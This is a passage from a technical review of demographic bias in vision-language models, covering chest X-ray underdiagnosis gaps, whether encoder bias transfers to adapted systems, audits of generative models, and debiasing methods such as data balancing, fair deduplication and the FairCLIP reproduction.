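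FHIBE is also small for comparing narrowly defined groups. Dividing people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine photos each. Its subjects are mostly centred and close to the camera, and models do better on many tasks with FHIBE than with photos from the web. Extending it would be expensive, since the photos cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform together cost another $450,000.

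### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

In medicine, a performance gap can mean that one group's illnesses go untreated more often. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model initialized with OpenAI's CLIP weights and trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. CheXzero diagnoses zero-shot, by comparing an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

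They measured the share of ill patients whom the model missed in each group, and subtracted one group's share from the other's:

$$\text{underdiagnosis gap} = \frac{\text{missed}_A}{\text{ill}_A} - \frac{\text{missed}_B}{\text{ill}_B}$$

On 666 X-rays that radiologists had also read, CheXzero's overall accuracy was comparable to theirs or better, but its gaps in missed illness by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists'. If a model misses 30 of 100 ill women and 20 of 100 ill men, for example, the gap is 10 points. In MIMIC, a much larger collection from a Boston hospital, CheXzero wrongly judged women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 to be healthy more often than others, and it made this error even more often for Black women.

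The same pattern appeared in Spanish X-rays, which covered 48 kinds of finding. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The 100-point age gap for tracheostomy tubes may be unreliable, because only 163 images showed a tube and one of the age groups may have contained very few of them. The p-values for the comparison with radiologists, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, probably come from resampling the same 666 X-rays many times, which exaggerates the certainty.

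Differences in how common illness is across groups may help explain these gaps. A shortage of training images doesn't explain them well, because women account for 48% of the images in MIMIC, CheXzero's training set, and patients aged 18 to 40 account for about as many as patients over 80. Suppose the model flags any score above 0.5 and gives older patients higher scores because they are ill more often. Two people with equally clear signs of pneumonia might then score 0.45 at age 30 and 0.60 at age 85, and the model would miss only the younger one. Consistent with this, the groups that CheXzero wrongly called healthy more often were also wrongly called ill less often. The radiologists had smaller gaps, which suggests that gaps this large are avoidable.

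CheXzero's embeddings contain information that could let it treat groups differently. A simple classifier using its embeddings of 480 X-rays could distinguish Black patients from others with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at identifying race. This doesn't prove that CheXzero uses race in its diagnoses. Adding the patient's group to the prompt reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia. It's also unclear whether vision-language training causes the gaps, because a conventional classifier had larger gaps on MIMIC but generally smaller ones on X-rays from other hospitals.

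Changing only the patient's stated race and sex gives a more direct test. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts, four when the models answered several times and took the most common answer, and none when the models reasoned step by step. Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances in which accuracy was significantly lower for one racial group. The researchers call this disproportionate, but with four groups, chance alone would give two or three.

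## Does the bias survive when a model is adapted to a task?

CheXzero is a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained further on chest X-rays, so the gaps between patient groups in its missed diagnoses could come from the web data, the X-rays or both. The same uncertainty applies to almost any system built on a pretrained encoder. The effect of an encoder's bias on the finished system is called bias transfer. The evidence for it is much stronger when developers use the encoder unchanged than when they train a system around it.

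### Searching with an unchanged encoder

An image search with CLIP simply returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Ghate and colleagues tested how closely the results follow the encoder's own associations, using two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2. One of their experiments went like this:

1. They took portraits from the Chicago Face Database and blended photos within each group, which gave them 1,000 images each of Asian, Black and White men and women.
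2. For each image, they measured whether its embedding was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, using the 25 most extreme words of each kind in sentences such as "This is the word happy."
3. They retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the image, from a list of about 20,000 words that people had rated, and averaged the ratings.
4. They computed the rank correlation between the results of steps 2 and 3 over the 1,000 images of a group.

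The score in step 2 is the embedding association test's score for a single image, divided by the standard deviation of the image's similarities to all the words.

Other experiments searched for images with text, or started from pleasant and unpleasant items and counted how often each group appeared in the results. The table gives the average correlations:

| Query and measured result | Images to text | Text to images |
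|---|---|---|
| Social groups; pleasantness of the results | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant items; groups in the results | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Baseline: pleasant or unpleasant items; pleasantness of the results | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Baseline: social groups; groups in the results | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The main result is an average of 0.83 over 114 analyses. Without the 42 baselines, which only check that the search works, the average over the remaining 72 is still 0.82.

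Correlations this high are unsurprising, because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relation isn't trivial, since it varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved images for group names, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They suggest that Black and Asian men are under-represented in the training data, but their evidence is counts from Google's book archive, which the models weren't trained on.

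A more serious limitation is that each correlation compares images within a single group. The correlation for Black women shows that the photos with the most unpleasant associations also retrieve the most unpleasant words. It doesn't measure the gap between Black women and other groups, which is the social bias that matters. The encoders certainly have this gap. On a standardised scale, Black women scored −1.43 and Black men −1.31, while White men and women scored about 0.45 and Asian women 1.21. The gap probably carries over to the search, which uses the same similarities, but the correlations within groups would be just as high if it didn't.

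Ghate and colleagues also warn that larger models pass on more bias, because correlations tended to be higher for the larger of two CLIP models (0.88 against 0.78 for photos of White women, for instance). Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger one also had higher correlations in the baseline without social groups, so it may represent pleasantness more consistently. Ghate and colleagues cite *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* for the claim that CLIP models become more biased as they grow, but that paper's regression found no significant effect of size.

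### Ten encoders and one language model

Ramos and colleagues compared models instead of images, to see whether a more biased encoder leads to a more biased system. They picked ten of the 29 CLIP models that Cherti and colleagues had trained to study scaling, all with accuracies between 60% and 65%, so that differences in ability would not be mistaken for effects of bias. They connected each encoder to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and trained only the two-layer connector between them, first on about 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images. All ten systems had the same training data and settings.

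The team measured both kinds of bias at both stages:

| Stage | Performance gap | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | How often it finds the right caption for each group's photos | How unevenly groups appear in searches for neutral descriptions |
| Finished system | Accuracy of answers and quality of captions for each group | How far answers exaggerate links with a group, and how much more the captions reveal about a person's group than human captions do |

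For the performance gaps, they turned the scores $r_a$ of the *n* groups into shares and measured how far the shares were from equal:

$$d = \sum_{a} p_a \ln \frac{p_a}{1/n}, \qquad p_a = \frac{r_a}{\sum_{a'} r_{a'}}$$

If an encoder finds the right caption for 60% of photos of women and 50% of photos of men, the shares are 0.545 and 0.455, and *d* is about 0.004. Swapping the two groups would give the same *d*, so it measures the size of a gap but not its direction.

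The team calculated 28 rank correlations between encoder bias and downstream bias, combining the measures with attributes such as gender and skin tone. None was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest (0.61, p = 0.06) was between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the finished system, which are not quite the same thing. The team also checked whether the gaps kept the same direction, and found that an encoder that did better on photos of lighter-skinned people did not reliably produce a system that answered questions about them more accurately.

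Ramos and colleagues argue that training makes the systems alike. Because the language model is frozen, every connector has to learn to produce vectors that this one model can use, whatever encoder it started from. To test this, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of images in a dataset, which gave one list of numbers per model, and then computed the cosine similarity between the lists. The average was 0.940 for the encoders before training, with a standard deviation of 0.017, and 0.994 for the outputs of the trained connectors, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If this explanation is right, the remaining differences in downstream bias would be mostly noise.

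### Is encoder bias irrelevant after adaptation?

Ramos and colleagues tested too few models to support their conclusion that pretraining bias becomes "largely irrelevant to downstream bias". With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test of this size would detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 encoders, which is roughly the whole collection, and the others vary more in accuracy than these ten.

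The 28 results are stronger evidence together than separately. If the true correlation were 0.5 for every combination, about eight should have reached significance. The strongest result is only weak evidence of transfer, since the largest of 28 independent correlations would typically be about 0.7 even with no transfer. The tests aren't independent, because they share the same ten encoders, and this weakens the argument. Moderate transfer on every measure still seems unlikely, but the tests could easily have missed it on a few.

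Unreliable measurements make real transfer harder to see. If $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the correlations between repeated measurements of encoder bias and of downstream bias, then roughly

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_X\, \rho_Y}$$

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Ramos and colleagues' results suggest that encoder bias is this hard to measure reliably. They ranked all 29 encoders by gender bias on a full set of photos and again on five subsets. The full ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked photos, but only 0.29 with the one on music photos, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The encoder that was fourth least biased overall was the most biased on guitars. Some of these subsets may be small (the minimum was 100 images), so part of the disagreement is probably chance.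 Even so, one bias score is a poor predictor of an encoder's bias on a different set of photos.

The choice of encoders also limits the conclusion. All ten were trained on LAION data, and the comparison of 131 CLIP models found that the training dataset was the main predictor of encoder bias. Bias may vary more among encoders from OpenAI, Google and Apple, which would make transfer easier to detect.

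Even a large and precise version of the experiment would miss biases that all the encoders share. Take four invented encoders, each with a gap between men and women in how often it applies a crime label, and the systems built from them:

| Encoder | Gap in the encoder | Gap in the system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 32 points |
| B | 31 points | 30 points |
| C | 32 points | 33 points |
| D | 33 points | 31 points |

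The rank correlation is exactly zero even though every system is about as biased as its encoder, because a correlation across models tests only whether the differences between encoders survive adaptation. The encoders may well share a bias, since Girrbach and colleagues found similar links between data and encoder bias in 12 CLIP models.

The evidence for convergence has a related weakness. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, and another gives the same pairs 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75. The models rank the pairs in opposite orders, but the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.994. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity doesn't subtract an average first, so lists of positive numbers score high almost automatically. The rise from 0.940 could therefore be partly due to the connectors giving the language model more similar representations of all images. It doesn't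 show that the systems are alike in how they treat men and women.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the encoder still matters. When the researchers suppressed features that respond to gender in the encoder of InternVL2, a generative model, the share of questions the model answered differently for men and women fell by 40% to 50%. This shows that the system uses the encoder's information about gender. The stereotype itself could still come from the language model, because a language model can't treat men and women differently if it can't tell them apart.

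### When does new training overwrite an old bias?

In image classifiers, a bias learned in pretraining can survive adaptation to a new task. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photos in ImageNet, trained a classifier on the images, and then adapted it to other tasks whose training images had no squares. The square still caused errors on the new tasks, and the effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network.

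Their explanation starts from a simple linear classifier with weights *w*. For a new image with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, each training step moves the weights along

$$\nabla \ell = \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

where σ turns the classifier's score into a probability. The step is a multiple of the image's own features. If the feature for yellow squares is zero in every new image, its weight never changes, however long the training lasts. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a bias in place simply because the new data never test it.

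Ordinary biases behaved the same way. The team trained a classifier on photos in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, then fine-tuned it on photos of dogs and cats without people. It was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present, even after they had retrained every layer. In another experiment, they took a CelebA model that had learned to associate men with old age and retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women. The association persisted. Balanced data did remove the yellow square bias when they retrained all the layers.

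Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic, and they attribute the difference to Salman and colleagues' use of frozen layers. Wang and Russakovsky always retrained the whole network, so their results are an upper limit on what fine-tuning can do. They compared a model pretrained to classify gender with models pretrained on less gendered tasks, and fine-tuned each to recognise 11 facial attributes from 1,024 images. The gendered model produced more bias on only four attributes. Its disadvantage disappeared as the number of fine-tuning images increased, at about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

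They then took an attribute that is more common among men in their data, so that women made up only 20% of the faces with eye bags. A pretrained model fine-tuned on such data wrongly reported eye bags far more often in men. Wang and Russakovsky raised women's share in the fine-tuning data and left the test data as they were:

| Women's share of faces with eye bags | Extra false reports for men, new images added | Extra false reports for men, existing images reweighted |
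|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 45 points |
| 30% | 27 points | 34 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 17 points |

Moving from 20% to 30% with new images nearly halved the bias without reducing performance. The models' score for telling faces with and without eye bags apart (chance is 0.5) stayed at 0.88, then fell to 0.85 at 40%. A small change in data also helped with household objects. With only 128 fine-tuning images, raising the share from Dollar Street from 10% to 20% increased an ImageNet model's top-five accuracy on Dollar Street from 8.4% to 21.7%. A model pretrained on the more diverse GeoDE photos scored 13.1% with the original 10%. Fine-tuning on a few more Dollar Street photos therefore helped more than starting from a model pretrained on more diverse data.

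Rebalancing didn't work as well for text. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*). Reducing gender bias in its word embeddings beforehand made almost no difference, and the classifier still recognised surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as those described as "she". A version trained from random weights, which had no pretraining bias to transfer, had much the same pattern across occupations (correlation 0.93).

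Encoder and downstream bias were nevertheless correlated, at 0.43 across the 28 occupations. Using a regression, Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the fine-tuning data, which contain many of the same cultural patterns as the pretraining text. Web captions and the datasets used to fine-tune vision-language models may also share stereotypes, so a correlation between bias at the two stages would not by itself show transfer.

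But when Steed and colleagues equalised the pronouns within each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. They suggest this was because the surrounding wording still differed. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, they deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. This removed the original pattern of bias from a model without pretraining but not from the pretrained one, which fits Salman and colleagues' explanation. If a word never appears in the new data, fine-tuning provides little signal to change the model's existing associations with it.

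The closest earlier work on vision-language models is *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, by Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023). They gave three families of models an extra round of pretraining in which captions such as "A woman walking her dog" gradually became "A person walking their dog". They then fine-tuned the original and altered models on the same tasks. The extra round had no consistent effect on how far the fine-tuned models exaggerated gender associations. On one set of visual questions, for example, the exaggeration fell for a version of ALBEF and rose for BLIP.

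The altered models did, however, mostly have smaller performance gaps between groups in image search and on VQAv2, where one model's gap shrank by 4.5 points. So a change in pretraining can still affect fairness after fine-tuning, at least by one measure, even though Cabello and colleagues call bias before and after fine-tuning independent. Most of their results come from single training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

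These experiments suggest that further training removes an existing bias most reliably when the data contain the cue without its usual label and when training can change the layers that carry the cue. In Ramos and colleagues' systems, the encoder stayed frozen, so of the parts that carry the cue, training could change only the connector. Nobody knows how often their fine-tuning data contained the cue without its usual label.

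### Small gaps and large ratios

Generative models go through several more stages of training before release, and people can then use them for decisions about other people. *FairLens*, published in September 2026, tests eight of these models with 69 questions about each face. Besides questions that a face can't settle, such as whether someone is a criminal, it includes some that supply the evidence, for example by stating that a candidate is qualified. For each group *g*, the researchers count answers that would disadvantage the person, such as "Suspect" or a refusal to invite a qualified candidate, and report the largest difference between groups:

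$$r_g = \frac{\text{adverse answers}_g}{\text{all answers}_g}, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_{g,\,g'} |r_g - r_{g'}|$$

These are the results for six of the models. Unsupported labels are answers other than "Cannot tell" to questions about roles or status that a face can't settle:

| Model | Sound answers | Gap in adverse answers | Unsupported labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 points | 5.4% |
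| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 points | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 77.1% | 0.2 points | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 points | 31.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 35.0% | 4.0 points | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 points | 99.0% |

The gaps look small, but an average gap can hide large relative differences. The researchers give these examples:

| Model and subject | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap | Ratio |
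|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian people, 0.1% | Black people, 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

InternVL3 gave adverse answers nine times as often for Black people as for Asian people, but the gap was under one percentage point, or 80 extra adverse answers for Black people in every 10,000. Llama's ratio was only 1.3, but its gap amounted to about 1,180 extra adverse answers for men in every 10,000. An audit needs both the ratio, which measures how unequal the treatment is, and the gap, which measures how many people it affects.

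The ninefold ratio is also fragile. The rate covers six healthcare questions about each of 171 Asian and 353 Black faces, so the percentages correspond to about 1 adverse answer in 1,026 and 19 in 2,118. One more adverse answer about an Asian face would have halved the ratio. Several of the 19 could come from the same few photos, and the researchers report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They also count saying that a patient needs urgent attention as adverse, whereas in the chest X-ray tests the harm came from overlooking illness.

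None of this shows where a bias began, because the eight models differ in their encoders, language models, web data and later tuning all at once. If one of them calls Black people sick more often, it may have learned the association from image captions, ordinary text or the examples used to train it as an assistant. Training a model to decline such questions can also hide an association without removing it. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about GPT-5.2 for outsiders to distinguish these possibilities.

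Asking models the same questions with and without pictures helps slightly in locating the source of bias. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, found that replacing written descriptions with images lowered models' fairness scores by 0.291 on average, and that the drop depended on the model family, not on scale alone. In a similar test of GPT-4o on educational questions, *Edu-MMBias* (2026) reports negligible bias with text and a sharp rise with images, especially for race, social class and health. The paper suggests that pictures bypass safeguards the model learned for text. These results point to how models handle images, but the encoder, the connector or a lack of safety training with pictures could each produce them. The difference could also come from details in a photo that a written description leaves out.

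The answer may also differ between models. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reduced gender bias in one component at a time. In CLIP, changing the image encoder removed most of the gap between men and women, while in Google's generative model PaliGemma 2, changing the text side nearly eliminated it.

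## What reduces the bias, and does the reduction hold under attack?

A model's bias can come from its web data, its encoder or its later tuning, so developers can try to reduce it at any of those stages. In one set of tests, balancing the training data weakened the link between gender and occupation by roughly 10% to 30% without lowering accuracy. Editing a trained model takes fewer resources, but the benefit depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and one well-known method had no reliable benefit when another team repeated the work. Debiased models have also been about as easy to manipulate as ordinary ones.

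### Balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 contrastive models to find out how much balanced data reduces bias. They studied association bias between gender and occupation, and representation bias, which is a general preference for one group. For example, a model has representation bias if it gives "man" a higher probability than "woman" on photos that contain no evidence of either.

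Their algorithm gives each training pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. Let *s* be 1 if the pair shows a man and 0 if it shows a woman, let *y* be 1 if the pair concerns a certain occupation, and let π be the share of men that the developer wants. The weights must satisfy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\pi)\,y\,]\big| \le \varepsilon_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\pi)\,]\big| \le \varepsilon_R$$

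where the two ε are small tolerances. The left condition brings the share of men within the occupation close to π, and the right one does the same for the whole dataset. With 1,000 invented pairs and π = 0.5, the result could look like this:

| | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 420 | 480 | 420 | 420 |

Managers make up 16% of the men and 4% of the women before balancing, and 4.5% of both afterwards. Balancing removes 12% of the pairs in this example, and removed about 10% in the real experiments.

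Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but training on more data didn't. Without balancing, longer training strengthened the association between gender and occupation. The balanced models could still tell men from women about as well as the others, so the drop in bias didn't come from losing the ability to recognise gender.

A model can still learn a stereotype indirectly even if equal numbers of men and women appear as pilots, because it may link cockpits with machines, and machines with men. The team therefore made another version of the data in which gender was also unrelated to words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias further, but it made association bias worse than plain balancing did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

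When the team switched between original and balanced data during training, representation bias depended on which data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of order. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference for "man" but not a stereotype about pilots, and the team recommends using balanced data from the start.

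Balancing improved image classification on average and worsened image and text search. It mostly removes pairs that show people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in more than 40% of the photos in COCO, a common test for search. The loss disappeared in a larger experiment with SigLIP, 10 billion training examples and a filter for caption quality. To measure bias there, the team gave the model one photo of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, say, a nurse. The bias figures below are for the most biased occupation, in percentage points between how often the model chose each gender:

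| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Bias on UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Bias on MIAP, photos of people in everyday scenes | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

On FairFace, the model chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time before balancing and 65% afterwards, so most of the bias remained. The small gains in accuracy could be due to chance, since the table compares only one model of each kind. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing "insufficient" for fair behaviour downstream, meaning in classification and search with the encoder unchanged. They didn't adapt the models to new tasks, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would remain after adaptation.

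### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Developers also delete near-duplicates from web data to save computation, and this can change who appears in the data, much as quality filtering does. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, compared an existing method, SemDeDup, with a version designed to keep more varied people. Both work as follows:

1. CLIP embeds every image, and a program sorts the embeddings into 50,000 clusters.
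2. Within each cluster, the program looks for sets of images with very similar embeddings.
3. It keeps one image from each set and deletes the rest.

From each cluster, SemDeDup keeps the image farthest from the centre. FairDeDup compares the images it has kept so far with 110 descriptions of people that combine age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity. It then keeps the image that best fits the least represented description. In a cluster of photos of doctors, for example, it might keep a photo of an older woman if most of the doctors kept so far were young men.

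The team trained a medium CLIP encoder on all of LAION-400M and on halves chosen by each method. Accuracy barely changed: the right ImageNet class was among the top five answers 89.9% of the time with all the data and 89.7% with either half. Gaps between groups changed more. These results are for FACET's 52 classes of people, and each number is a difference in the share of people whom the model classified correctly, in points:

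| Groups compared | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and young, average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

For gender, FairDeDup mainly undid the harm from ordinary deduplication. The results for age were mixed, both here and in searches on FairFace. In the FairFace searches, the most over-represented age group typically appeared about 27% more often than its share of the photos when the model was trained on all the data, 25% more often with SemDeDup and 34% more often with FairDeDup. For race, the figure fell from 54% with all the data to 49% with SemDeDup and 45% with FairDeDup.

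The largest gaps are weak evidence because each comes from one training run and a single class with possibly as few as 25 people per group. FairDeDup's effect on the data also seems small. When Slyman and colleagues applied both methods to FACET's own labelled photos, the share of people not labelled as masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and 32.3% with FairDeDup. If the change in LAION-400M was equally small, some of the 5-point difference in the largest gender gap is probably due to chance.

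### Removing gender from the embedding

Many debiasing methods alter the embeddings of a trained encoder and leave the training data unchanged. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) compares several of them on CLIP.

The simplest method estimates how much information each dimension of the embedding carries about gender and drops the dimensions that carry the most. Dropping more dimensions reduced bias further, but it also lowered accuracy on tasks unrelated to gender, because those dimensions carry other information too.

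Another method leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds learned tokens to text prompts such as "a photo of a smart person". During training, a second network predicts a person's gender from the similarities between photos and prompts, and training adjusts the tokens to make this prediction harder. An ordinary contrastive loss on captioned photos helps keep the prompts useful.

The third method, fair PCA, looks for a projection of the embeddings after which no linear function of them correlates with gender. With two groups, the essential step is to remove the direction that separates their average embeddings, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$:

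$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|}$$

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the average embedding is (0.5, 0.2) for men and (0.1, 0.2) for women. If the text "manager" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), its dot product is 0.46 with the men's average and 0.22 with the women's average. Here *u* is (1, 0), so the projection sets the first dimension to zero, and both dot products become 0.16.

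Equal averages don't guarantee equal search results. If half the men had a second value of 0 and half had 0.4, while every woman had 0.2, the averages would still match, but a search for the ten best managers would return only men. Even so, fair PCA worked very well on most of the tasks Ali and colleagues tried, with a minor loss of accuracy. They recommend choosing a method for each use, because none was best at everything.

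### A simple baseline

A developer can balance image search results without changing the model. To find ten photos of doctors, the system searches for "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and returns the top five from each. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* that this baseline beat several of the more sophisticated methods in Ali and colleagues' comparison.

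That's less surprising than it sounds if the goal is an even split, because merging the two lists produces one by design, as long as CLIP recognises "male" and "female" correctly. Whether an even split is fair depends on the purpose of the search. Suppose a collection has photos of 80 male and 20 female doctors, and a search returns ten:

| Goal | Men returned | Women returned | Share of all men | Share of all women |
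|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for each photo | 8 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Equal representation | 5 | 5 | 6.25% | 25% |

No search of this collection can both return an even split and give each photo the same chance of being chosen. Ali and colleagues found that existing methods tend to favour one goal or the other, often without their developers saying which they want. An even split makes sense for illustrating an article about doctors, but giving each photo the same chance seems fairer for choosing among job applicants.

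The measure also affects how biased CLIP appears. An earlier study found that, for queries that didn't mention gender, an average of 6.4 of CLIP's top ten results showed men. Ali and colleagues object that this average ignores how many men the collection contains. The average can also hide opposite stereotypes. If "home-maker" returned only women and "technician" only men, the average across the two queries would look balanced.

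The merged search can balance only the groups that someone has specified, it requires identifying which queries are about people, and it does not help with classification.

### Editing a generative model's hidden layers

In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) alter the internal vectors of generative models while the models run. They ask the models questions such as which gender can do a better job as a computer scientist, and count an answer as fair if it treats the groups as equal. In several late layers, they average the vectors that lead to fair answers to get a fair direction, and average those that lead to biased answers to get a biased one. For new questions, they remove the part of each vector that lies along the biased direction and strengthen the fair direction.

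These are the results for two open models on PAIRS, a set of matched pictures in which only the person's gender or race differs. The last column is accuracy on ordinary questions about photos:

| Model | Fair answers, gender | Fair answers, race | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 77% → 84% | 68% → 77% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 75% → 86% | 73% → 81% | 80.1% → 80.0% |

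The method needs no retraining and hardly affects general accuracy. However, the published formula doesn't fit the accuracy result, because its last step projects each vector onto the fair direction. Taken literally, that would erase everything else the model needs to answer a question, so the working code presumably removes less information.

The test is also narrow because Lan and colleagues told the models to treat pictures as a reference and not as strong evidence, so the scores measure bias about groups in general. A model that has learned to answer "both" could still give different answers about a man and a woman in matching photos.

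### The reproduction of FairCLIP

FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP with an extra term for fairness. The original experiments used eye scans and doctors' notes to diagnose glaucoma, and the claim was that FairCLIP made the diagnoses both fairer and more accurate. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{a} d\big(D_{\text{all}},\, D_a\big)$$

where $D_{\text{all}}$ is the distribution of similarities between scans and their own notes, $D_a$ is the same distribution for patients in group *a*, and λ sets how much the fairness term counts. The distance *d*, called the Sinkhorn distance, is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

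Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the work with data from the same 10,000 patients. They found that the original code computed the similarities differently from the paper's description and used the test set to choose the best model, which tends to inflate results. They used separate validation data to choose their models.

The next table compares FairCLIP with CLIP fine-tuned on the same scans without the fairness term. Overall performance is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a patient with glaucoma above one without it. Guessing would score 50. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between groups in how often the model predicts glaucoma. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

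| Attribute | Performance, plain | Performance, FairCLIP | Gap, plain | Gap, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 8.8 ± 5.7 | 11.8 ± 6.8 |
| Gender | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 65.7 ± 2.0 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.2 |
| Ethnicity | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 65.3 ± 4.2 | 11.4 ± 4.9 | 5.5 ± 5.5 |
| Language | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 64.2 ± 1.6 | 7.4 ± 6.1 | 5.3 ± 5.0 |

The claimed gains did not hold. Performance fell by 4 to 6 points for every attribute. The gaps grew for race and gender and shrank for ethnicity and language, but most of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs. The apparent improvements for ethnicity and language are also based on few patients. Non-Hispanic patients make up 95.8% of the data and English speakers 97.3%, so a test set of 2,000 would contain only about 84 Hispanic patients.

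Bakker and colleagues also rewrote the code to match the paper. This version performed about as well as plain fine-tuning for gender and language but worse for race and ethnicity, with scores ranging from 59.5 ± 4.8 to 71.0 ± 2.0. On FairFace gender recognition, FairCLIP and plain fine-tuning scored almost the same.

For Black patients, FairCLIP's fairness term cut the distance it was designed to reduce from about 12,000 with plain fine-tuning to about 31, but the diagnoses didn't become fairer. A likely reason is that the term makes groups alike in how closely scans match their own notes. The diagnosis depends instead on whether a scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma", so error rates can still differ widely between groups.

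*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) gives a more favourable account of FairCLIP, on chest X-rays. It reports that FairCLIP improved fairness by race by 33.84% when used zero-shot and by 14.14% after transfer learning, compared with 31.89% after transfer learning for the paper's own method. The "adversarial" in the paper's full title refers to a way of removing bias, not to attacks. These figures average percentage changes over five fairness measures, so a large relative change in one small gap can dominate them. FairCLIP may still help with some kinds of images, but the eye-scan results no longer support that.

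### Bias from the model and bias from the image collection

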